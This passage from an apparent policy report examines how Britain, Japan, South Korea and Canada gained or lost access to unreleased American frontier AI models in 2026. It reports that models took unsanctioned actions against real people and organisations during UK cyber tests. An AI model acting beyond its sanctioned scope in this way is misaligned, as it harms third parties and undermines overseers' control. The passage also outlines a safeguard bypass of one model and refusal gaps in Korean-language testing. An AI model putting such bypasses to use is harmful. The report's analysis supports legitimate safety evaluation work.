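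Because the criteria for the threshold are secret, a foreign institute can't argue that a particular model falls below it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this secrecy with the EU AI Office's powers to request access, which come from a published law.

A developer breaks no law if it declines the first look. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary in form but backed by significant institutional machinery. At the July hearing, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's route. After the events of June, developers had good reason to believe him. The government can also reward cooperation, since a company with close ties to the security agencies may find it easier to win their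 contracts.

### A request with nothing behind it

The least formal method is for an official to ask the company, by phone or in a meeting, to delay the test. The company can legally refuse, but it then risks the government turning to a more formal method.

Anthropic seems to have taken that risk in June. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had asked the company to pause its latest models and sent the letter when that failed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, similarly said that Anthropic had refused to fix the alleged flaw or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein. Both accounts come from the government's side, and Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding.

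OpenAI, by contrast, kept foreign customers out without being ordered to. On 26 June it limited the preview of its next model to the United States, according to *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal. Mayer Brown, which describes the launch without naming the company, says the developer showed the government what the model could do and then, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The developer called this a "short-term step" towards wider release in the following weeks.

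Anthropic refused a request and lost its two best models for 18 days, while OpenAI agreed to one and went ahead with its launch. Two companies are a small sample, but their competitors will have noticed the difference. The events of June are better evidence about *q* in the earlier sum than the Pentagon dispute, because they concerned who could use a model. But the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, so Anthropic's poor relations with the administration may have mattered as much as its refusal.

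The courts are slow to protect against this kind of pressure. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute and called the government's supporting record "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her warning that national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate". But her ruling came six months after the ban, and a pre-release test has to happen within weeks.

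A foreign institute may also find it hard to prove that the US government made a request. An export order is a document that a journalist can obtain and a customer can challenge, but after a quiet request, the developer may tell the institute only that the timing doesn't work. A request in September 2026 concerned UK AISI.

### The American case for keeping models at home

The administration has serious reasons for caution, one of which is the risk of theft. Protecting American intellectual property from adversaries is a stated aim of the June order, and Anthropic has warned that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models by questioning them systematically. An allied institute does not intend to do this, but a tester with high query limits and access to log-probabilities collects material that would help someone copy a model, and spies might break into the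 institute to get it.

Another reason is that the government wants to repair American systems first. The official who spoke to Axios said that the models had to stay locked until the government's national-security systems were better protected, perhaps within weeks. A model that finds software flaws quickly gives an advantage to whoever uses it first, so a government will want to fix the flaws in its own systems before others can look for them. For this reason, the executive order sets up a clearing house, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding flaws and distributing repairs.

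A delay of a few weeks would be worth accepting if it prevented a serious attack, but Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the June shutdown did not improve safety at all. The shutdown took the models away from American defenders as well. Allied governments and companies run much of the same software as American ones, and an unpatched flaw in a British hospital's network can help attackers reach its suppliers elsewhere.

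The immediate reason for the letter was an alleged flaw in Fable's safeguards, which another company, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials how to bypass. Sacks said the method could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the method mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix any errors, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings agreed that the prompts were questions "normal defenders would ask AI". Kessler insisted that the government had acted on its own evaluation, and pointed to the US centre as the body that assesses such risks.

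Outsiders can't settle this without seeing that evaluation. A writer for War on the Rocks argues that even if the government was right about the flaw, it needed a standard process for checking such a claim and choosing a proportionate remedy.

The main reply to the security case is that foreign testers can find flaws that American testers miss, though the benefit depends on how much their methods differ. Suppose the US centre has a 60 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, and UK AISI, working independently, has the same chance. The probability that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the American team alone. If the British team uses nearly the same methods, it might catch only a tenth of what the Americans missed, and the probability that both miss the flaw would be 36 per cent.

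The Fable 5 case gives this argument mixed support. Amazon's method, whatever its value, came to the government's attention only after the launch, although British and American testers had both examined the safeguards. The case supports having more people test the safeguards, but it doesn't show that British testers in particular would have caught the problem, or that excluding them would have made the model safer. RUSI's researchers expect that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need deeper access to help developers find jailbreaks. The table above suggests that deep access is also the kind Washington could most easily forbid.

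### The reaction in Brussels and other capitals

European politicians had talked for years about an American "kill switch" for technology, and many thought they had now seen one. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called the country's own AI capability the central question for its defence. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

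Nine days before the letter, the European Commission had published a plan to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe could not risk relying on others for the technology that runs its hospitals and energy grids. The Commission aims to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years and estimates the total investment needed at about €422 billion over a decade, though it had not confirmed who would pay. After the shutdown, members of the European Parliament demanded faster action. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Britain.

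Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thought the order might reflect a real security concern or a disproportionate response to one. In *The Anthropic episode*, he rejected the idea that it was a deliberate kill switch against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, because the order covered every country alike and the known accounts of its origin concern a jailbreak. But a European hospital or safety institute loses access whatever the motive.

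CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that overly strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch suppliers, or other countries to develop alternatives, even inferior ones. This may harm the United States in the longer term, which gives American officials some reason to use the power sparingly, but that would not help an institute that needs to test a model next month.

Trump, Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, travelled to the G7 summit in Évian, France, days after the shutdown. According to RUSI, European leaders met Trump and the AI companies there but did not discuss the directive. News did emerge that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to judge how serious a model's flaws are.

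## What happened to Britain's early access in 2026?

No British law requires developers to show the government an unreleased model. UK AISI got its early access by agreement, and for about two years the US government either supported the arrangement or left it alone. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two developers to withhold new models from British testers. In October Britain announced that its access would continue.

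### A promise made at a summit

Britain founded the institute in November 2023. That month, at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, developers agreed to submit new models for testing. The agreement carried no penalty, so Britain could threaten little besides bad publicity, and it was slow to take effect. In May 2024, according to Computer Weekly, a committee of MPs raised concerns about Politico reports that the institute couldn't get some developers' models before release. Wired-Gov recorded that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that didn't submit its models.

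The developers became more forthcoming in the summer of 2024, when Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of that model, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. The institute had tested more than 30 models by 28 April 2026, according to a written answer from the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though some may already have been on sale when it tested them. Narayan also wrote that the government wanted regulators to deal with most AI systems at the point of use, so the lack of a testing law was partly deliberate.

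The institute had its best access that spring. It tested Claude Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5's safeguards before that model launched in June. Then the US directive briefly cut off every foreign user, including the institute.

### What the British testers offer

Because UK AISI can't compel developers to cooperate, it has to make cooperation worth their time. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that the institute has drawn strong technical staff into government even though it pays less than private employers. They also credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. That figure comes from the institute's parent department and doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were.

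The institute also built Inspect, testing software that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use, including some in the United States. Because Inspect is open source, a developer can run tests in the same software as the institute, which makes a disputed result easier to check.

A test that the institute published on 1 December shows what a developer can learn from the institute. The test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network that Mythos Preview attacked in April had weak defences. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive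 Capabilities*.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed the test every time. Its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of tokens, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute had expected the test to remain useful for months.

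The simulated network had no human defenders, and OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But the results gave OpenAI an independent measurement of a large jump in ability between two generations of its models. The company could have built a similar test itself, but outsiders would have had less reason to believe the result. The institute also consulted the NCSC, which is part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, when designing its harder tests. This lets the institute draw on knowledge of real attacks that most private testers lack.

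Britain gains leverage from this because its testing is useful to developers. In the earlier sum, that usefulness raises *V*, the value to the developer of what the testers find, and good security at the institute would lower *c*, the cost of cooperating. Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC in October that most people he knew would name Britain as the leader in this kind of testing. "They are the best," he said. The repeated submission of new models is better evidence that developers value the work, since a company can offer praise without committing to anything.

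Being useful to developers gives the institute limited leverage, because a developer that refuses access loses only the institute's findings. It may not lose all of those if others can supply them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. The institute also needs access to stay useful. Testers who haven't seen the newest models can't easily tell whether their tests are still hard enough, and they have less to offer the next time they ask for access.

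### What happened between September and December

The table separates what people have said on the record from what the press has reported from unnamed sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5.1 without British testing | UK AISI's director, in a letter to MPs |
| Early September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI has already tested | The same letter, for the test |
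| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI | A senior US official and another person, both unnamed |
| 25 September | Bloomberg reports that a British official has confirmed Politico's story | An unnamed British official |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its position | Press report |
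| 12 October | Britain announces that access will continue | Narayan, in a speech |
| 1 December | UK AISI publishes results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI, with OpenAI confirming that the test of GPT-6.2 Astra began before release |

Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the institute had not received before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Similar bodies in the United States received it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chaired the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the launch that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Britain, like every other country outside the United States, had therefore lost defensive access as well as testing access.

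Anthropic announced that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use Mythos 5.1, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic reportedly gave the UK AI Security Institute no explanation.

In the same letter, de Zoete reported that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and was in daily conversation with its industry partners, including Anthropic. Two American developers had launched major models within days of each other, and only one had let the institute test its model first. Both companies were dealing with the same institute, so the testers' skills can hardly explain the difference, and something else must have influenced Anthropic's decision.

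Three weeks later, Politico reported the White House request. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated purpose was to secure American systems before partners receive the models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented.

It is unclear which models the request covered. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's story appeared. ITPro's account suggests that American officials wanted to review these new models first. If so, Britain had already lost its chance of early access to them when the public learned of the request. The institute could still have tested the models as an ordinary customer, but with the safeguards in place.

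### Why did the White House ask?

The senior US official told Politico that the developers were American, and described the request as established policy for every new frontier model. This seems at first to contradict the institute's record, since it could not have tested Fable 5 in the spring or Astra before its release if the US government had always kept new models from the British.

The official may have meant that American testers go first, which would not exclude the British. The June executive order describes such a head start, of up to 30 days. The British could then still have tested Astra if the American review ended early enough, and could have missed Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic didn't delay its launch for them. This reading fits most of the facts, but it depends on a generous interpretation of one sentence from an anonymous official. It also doesn't explain why the reports mention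 requests to OpenAI and Anthropic but not to Google.

British officials offered another explanation in early September, telling the Financial Times that the Mythos 5.1 decision pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. This doesn't fit OpenAI's behaviour that month. Nor does it fit Anthropic's announcement very well, since a company that wanted to keep foreigners out would have little reason to promise them access as quickly as possible.

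More probably, Anthropic was being careful. After the June shutdown and the promises Anthropic made to end it, the company might have waited for Washington's approval before sending a new model to London, even if no one had told it to. Politico suggested that Anthropic had so far complied with the White House request, but the published accounts don't say when the White House made it. If the request came after 1 September, Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 before anyone asked it to.

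A safety failure at the institute is another conceivable reason, but the US official gave Politico a different one, and the reports by ITPro and Bloomberg don't connect the failure to the change in Britain's access. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during the institute's cyber tests. The institute said it had changed its testing procedures in response.

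How much access Britain lost is also disputed. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The British official who spoke to Bloomberg confirmed the request existed, but that doesn't prove both companies obeyed it. The only loss on the record is access to Mythos 5.1.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between Politico's story on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October. The request must have begun before the first story, and the reversal may have come before the second. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1. Narayan's announcement came 41 days after its launch, and it is unclear from reports of his speech whether the institute had received the model by then.

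### Why did the access come back?

Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the Telegraph's news a big win for Britain. Narayan was more cautious in his speech the next day, saying that Britain had worked with the US government to "retain" its pre-release access to the most powerful models. He could say this without admitting that the access had ever stopped.

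The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, but Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives to talk, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. *The king and AI* (Chan, 2026) reported that the King had invited leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia to Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September.

The summit probably mattered less than Narayan implied. It took place a week before Politico's story, and its guests were company executives, although the request had come from the White House. The executives may have lobbied Washington on Britain's behalf, and any who valued the institute's findings had a reason to. But Prime Minister Andy Burnham could have raised the matter more directly when he met President Trump at the United Nations on 22 September. There is no public account of whether he did.

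The American review may also have finished. The reported aim was to delay the British until American systems were secure, and 17 days is well within the 30 that the June order allows. If so, Washington had no need to change its policy, and the same delay could happen with the next model. But Bloomberg describes the announcement as reversing a policy that required White House approval first, which suggests the policy did change. The two governments have not published any agreement that would settle the question.

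Washington may also have wanted the institute's results. The institute has a far larger budget than the US centre, so its continued access gives American officials a good deal of extra testing. If so, Britain's usefulness lowered *q*, the chance that Washington punishes a company for consenting, as well as raising *V* for the developers. But none of the officials quoted on the reversal gave this reason, and the Bloomberg, Reuters and AFP reports don't mention any British concession in return.

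The evidence that access resumed is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI said that the institute had examined a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and the model went on sale in mid-November, so OpenAI was sharing an unreleased model with the British after the September request. Reports of Narayan's speech name only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which the institute was already testing before Google released it to the public. This is weaker evidence that access resumed, because the reported White House request didn't involve Google and the institute already had a research partnership with Google DeepMind.

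There is no comparable public result for Anthropic. The institute said in December that it planned to run Zero Energy on other companies' models, and a result for a new Mythos model would be a good sign that the September exclusion had ended.

### What would make the access last?

Many British politicians want a law. In its response to the MPs' report of 2024, the government promised to consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and to give the institute a basis in law. Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes the second promise as strengthening the institute's voluntary work with developers. Even if the government had kept that promise, the institute might have become permanent without gaining any power to demand access to a model.

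Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill on 14 September, ten days before Politico's story. It pointed out that regulators have no power to test a system before release or to stop a release that poses unacceptable risks, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan told an audience at the Labour Party conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that British copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Even if Narayan was right, copyright law does not help Britain test models that companies build in California.

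By mid-October the government was nevertheless seeking new powers by another route, a late amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for essential services such as energy and health. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and impose sanctions on those that refuse. If a British energy company used an American model, for example, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and fall under the bill.

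Smith opposes the amendment, so she may be describing its widest possible reading. The bill had not passed by 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office summarised it that day in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The summary covers data centres, IT providers and the reporting of attacks but doesn't mention a power to test AI models. In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed three further amendments on legal powers for the institute itself, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. When that article appeared, the government had not accepted these amendments or a proposal for a single cyber regulator.

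Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made the fullest proposal. Its *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's protections. The MPs observe that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

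The House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. Under the proposals described in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training, block a model's deployment and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Keeping the two bodies separate would let the institute's scientists go on working with developers while the regulator handled enforcement. If the institute did both, developers might become less willing to share information that is hard to obtain by legal force, such as an engineer's frank account of what worries them.

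A legal right would have helped most in a case like September's. As the earlier calculation showed, a credible threat of a foreign fine can outweigh a mild American objection, but not an export order like the one in June.

The right would also have to be credible. The committee notes that most of the firms behind the strongest closed models are outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach". A regulator's main threat would therefore be to block the model in Britain, which would harm British users too. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulation for the delays. Her figures suggest that an AI law may have a modest effect, since Britain had no such law and its rate was still more than half the EU's.

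Without a law, Britain can try to make itself harder to leave out. The November budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting public services, though the government hasn't said how much will go to the institute. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to developers and other countries, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in late November. He wants the G20 to agree in 2027 on a "Manchester Compact" that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. The compact would need American consent, and AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

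Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should depend less on early access. They suggest that it set standards for the British companies that test AI commercially and research problems such as how to trace the actions of AI agents. Most of that work could continue even if Washington objected to early access again, but none of it would show Britain what an unreleased American model can do.

When Bloomberg asked Narayan on 12 October how long the arrangement would last, he said he was confident that the institute could test the latest generation of models. But he added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

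## What did Japan, South Korea and Canada obtain, and through whom?

Japan, South Korea and Canada gained access to Claude Mythos at the start of June 2026, when Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive access. None of the three is known to have received the model through its safety institute, as Britain had. Japan asked the US government for help, while South Korea and Canada each placed a national cybersecurity agency in the programme. The South Korean and Canadian safety institutes also dealt separately with American developers that year, on vaguer terms.

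### Japan's promise from the US Treasury

Japan worried mainly about its banks. In April Anthropic let some financial institutions use Mythos to look for weaknesses, but the largest Japanese banks were still waiting in May. On 14 May those banks sent representatives to a public-private working group on the threat. On 22 May Japan's financial regulator told institutions to consider shutting down their systems if other defences failed, according to The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*.

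The Japanese government had asked the United States for access to Mythos, according to Jiji Press (*「ミュトス」利用、日本の金融機関も＝１５０社・組織が新たに対象*). Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied at a meeting on 12 May, telling her that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would have the model within two weeks (Jiji, *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*). The reports quote no confirmation from the Treasury.

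The two weeks ended on 26 May without an announcement. Anthropic announced the expansion of Glasswing on 2 June, and Katayama then confirmed that the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among the new members, according to Jiji's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. People close to the matter expected the banks to include MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho.

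It is unclear which part of the government uses the model. Katayama spoke about protecting the financial system, and Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister for cybersecurity, promised to strengthen the whole country's defences. Matsumoto called it a significant step "that the door opened", according to Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*. Neither is reported to have mentioned Japan's AI Safety Institute.

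A week before the Mythos announcement, Katayama had said that major Japanese banks could also use GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model with similar capabilities. Having a second supplier reduced the banks' dependence on Anthropic but not on the United States.

### South Korea's cyber agency and its safety institute

The South Korean government negotiated with Anthropic directly. In early May an official at the Ministry of Science and ICT said that the country's AI safety institute and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which works on civilian cybersecurity, were in contact with the company. The ministry hoped to follow the example of UK AISI, according to *‘미토스 후폭풍’ 속 앤트로픽 임원 방한…한국, 프로젝트 참여 추진*, an article in the Seoul newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (경향신문). Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, was due to meet a vice-minister in Seoul on 11 May.

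South Korea's science ministry announced on 3 June that KISA had joined Glasswing alongside major South Korean companies, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. The purpose was to find security flaws and help fix them. The Financial Times had named Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom as members, but Samsung declined to comment, so KISA's membership is better documented than the companies'.

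Two weeks later, the safety institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. According to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026), the two will work on a global framework for evaluating AI security and exchange technical information to develop safety assessments suited to Korean language and society. They were to settle the details at a later meeting. OpenAI had already signed agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, though the article doesn't describe what the Japanese agreement contains.

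On 18 June the science ministry signed a similar memorandum with Anthropic. Under its terms, as summarised by 김 (2026), in *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대*, the two sides will:

- study how AI changes cyber attack and defence
- evaluate models' safety and the risk of misuse in Korean
- red-team autonomous agents, which means attacking them on purpose to find their weaknesses
- look for software flaws in finance and other sectors, and share information about threats quickly

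The safety institute is to work with Anthropic on the evaluations of models and agents.

Testing in Korean can reveal problems that English tests miss. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests from examples, and if few of those are in Korean, it may answer a question that it would have refused in English. Filters can have the same weakness, particularly with slang or a scam that imitates a local bank. Suppose a model refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests in English but only 95 in Korean. Korean speakers would get dangerous answers five times as often. Native speakers who know the country can write better test questions than a developer in San Francisco working from translations, so the institute can offer testing that few Americans could match.

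However, this kind of testing doesn't require early access, because the institute could send Korean questions to a model already on sale and compare the refusals with those in English. The published summaries of the two memoranda don't mention unreleased models, versions without safeguards or a minimum testing period, but the US centre's agreements explicitly cover models before release. South Korea may have obtained more, but what is public amounts to a promise to work together.

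Anthropic also had commercial reasons to sign. It had opened an office in Seoul the day before, its fourth in the Asia-Pacific region. The memorandum dated back to a February conversation between Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a summit in India. The company could have seen the agreement partly as an investment in a new market, which would not necessarily make it willing to hand over an unreleased model.

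### Canada's cyber centre and the Tumbler Ridge review

Canada's access to Mythos went to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals-intelligence agency. AI minister Evan Solomon confirmed this in a statement to BetaKit for its article *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. He said the access would help the country's cyber defenders understand vulnerabilities, test systems responsibly and protect government services and critical infrastructure.

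The report does not name any American official or Canadian minister as having arranged the access. Anthropic declined to say which other Canadian organisations had joined. Jon Ferguson, an executive at the body that runs Canada's internet domain, had suggested in May that Mythos might be more clever marketing than technological revolution, but he still thought it showed how exposed Canada was without its own AI capacity.

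The Canadian AI Safety Institute's main contact with an American developer that spring was with OpenAI, about a mass shooting rather than Mythos. On 10 February a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier for misuse connected with violence but had not told the police. She had got around the ban with a second account.

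Solomon called OpenAI's senior staff to Ottawa, and Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened new legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI wrote to Solomon that under its new rules it would have referred the account to the police, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. In early March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and to review older cases under the new rules. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) also reports that Solomon would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the company's model and advise his office.

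It is less certain what the institute then received. On 10 April Solomon said it had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). That claim of full access was evidently premature, because on 30 April he said the process wasn't finished. Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* quotes him as saying the institute was still working out "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get". The talks included sensitive information about algorithms.

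In the review, Solomon wanted to know how OpenAI decides that a user is dangerous enough to report, which he called "the black box of their enforcement threshold". A pre-release test of the model's abilities, however early, would not have shown this, because the decision depends on staff and company rules as well as on the model. Solomon noted that OpenAI's software had flagged the shooter's account and that human reviewers had decided not to send it to the police.

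Even so, the case shows how a government without a testing law can put pressure on an American company. Public anger made Fraser's threat of legislation believable, which made it riskier for OpenAI to refuse, and there was no reported objection from Washington to offset that pressure. Altman made several concrete concessions within a month of the shooting. But the pressure was hard to keep up. By the end of April, Solomon was saying that the government had to see OpenAI's information before it could regulate. That gave the company some control over the timetable, since providing the information late could also delay the law.

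### Who received access, and for what?

The table lists the arrangements on public record. The last column names the people or institutions known to have helped arrange each one.

| Recipient | What it obtained | Purpose | Who opened the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's government and several financial institutions | Mythos | Protecting the financial system and other networks | Anthropic, after Japan's request to Washington and Bessent's promise |
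| KISA and, reportedly, three large South Korean companies | Mythos | Finding and fixing security flaws | Anthropic, after talks with the science ministry |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Mythos | Protecting government services and infrastructure | Anthropic; no go-between named |
| South Korea's AI safety institute | Cooperation with OpenAI and Anthropic | Evaluation methods, tests in Korean, red-teaming of agents | Its own agreement with OpenAI, and the science ministry's with Anthropic |
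| Canadian AI Safety Institute | OpenAI's safety protocols, with the terms still under negotiation on 30 April | Reviewing how OpenAI handles dangerous users | Solomon, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting |

In all three countries, Mythos went to organisations that had systems to defend. The European Union's first confirmed recipient was similar. Its cybersecurity agency obtained Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Katayama publicly represented Japan's request, but the reports don't show that her finance ministry received the model.

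Much of this pattern follows from how Anthropic chose Glasswing's members. A spokesperson told BetaKit that the company was limiting the programme to national security bodies and organisations that manage critical infrastructure, such as power, water and healthcare. An institute that only tests models doesn't obviously fit either group. A request from one of the three institutes to test the model would have been a separate matter, so the list of members can't show that Anthropic would have refused it.

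South Korea comes closest to a fair comparison, because its safety institute and its cyber agency, KISA, were both in contact with the company and only KISA is known to have joined. But the press reports don't mention a refusal, and the institute may have been helping KISA with its application or may have decided that KISA could make better use of the model.

None of the news reports about these arrangements describes a pre-release test of an American model by the Japanese, South Korean or Canadian institute. Some tests may have gone unreported, because an institute may keep a test confidential at the developer's request or publish it on its own website without press coverage. But the lack of reports suggests that such tests were not a regular part of these countries' relations with the developers, since ministers in all three announced their access to Mythos within about a day of the expansion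 and would probably have been just as pleased to announce a test.

In Britain, by contrast, a single missed test made the news (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). A missed test at any of the other three institutes would have attracted no attention.

Lack of expertise probably isn't the whole explanation. All three countries belong to an international network of institutes that met in Seoul in July and completed its first guidance on how to evaluate advanced AI (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Through that work they know the methods and could use them on an unreleased model if a developer provided one, though this doesn't make them as capable as UK AISI, which has far more money than the Canadian institute.

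### Did Washington open the door?

The timing suggests that the US government influenced who joined Glasswing. In early May Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to the original 50. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the White House had asked the company not to expand the programme, and that Vice President JD Vance had expressed strong concern about Mythos to the heads of the leading AI companies. According to 경향신문, some observers concluded that South Korea would struggle to get access for a while.

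Four days after the Journal's report, Bessent promised Japan access, according to Katayama. Three weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as it had planned. The same day, President Trump signed the order inviting developers to work with officials in choosing early recipients of powerful models. The White House had presumably dropped its objection by then, perhaps in return for a say over the list, but neither side has described such a deal.

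While the White House opposed the expansion, Anthropic risked a quarrel with the American government if it gave Mythos to a Japanese bank. Once Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had promised the model to an ally, that risk would have come from refusing instead. Bessent also had an American reason to help, because the United States and Japan had agreed to respond together to cyberattacks on financial systems, and a successful attack on a large Japanese bank could quickly cause losses in New York.

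Bessent may still have made little difference. South Korea and Canada joined in the same expansion without any publicly known help from an American minister, so he could have been telling Katayama about a decision that already covered many countries. Anthropic was also talking to Tokyo directly. Three days after Bessent's meeting, Sellitto met the head of the governing party's cybersecurity group and said that the company hoped to cooperate fully, according to Jiji's *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos*.

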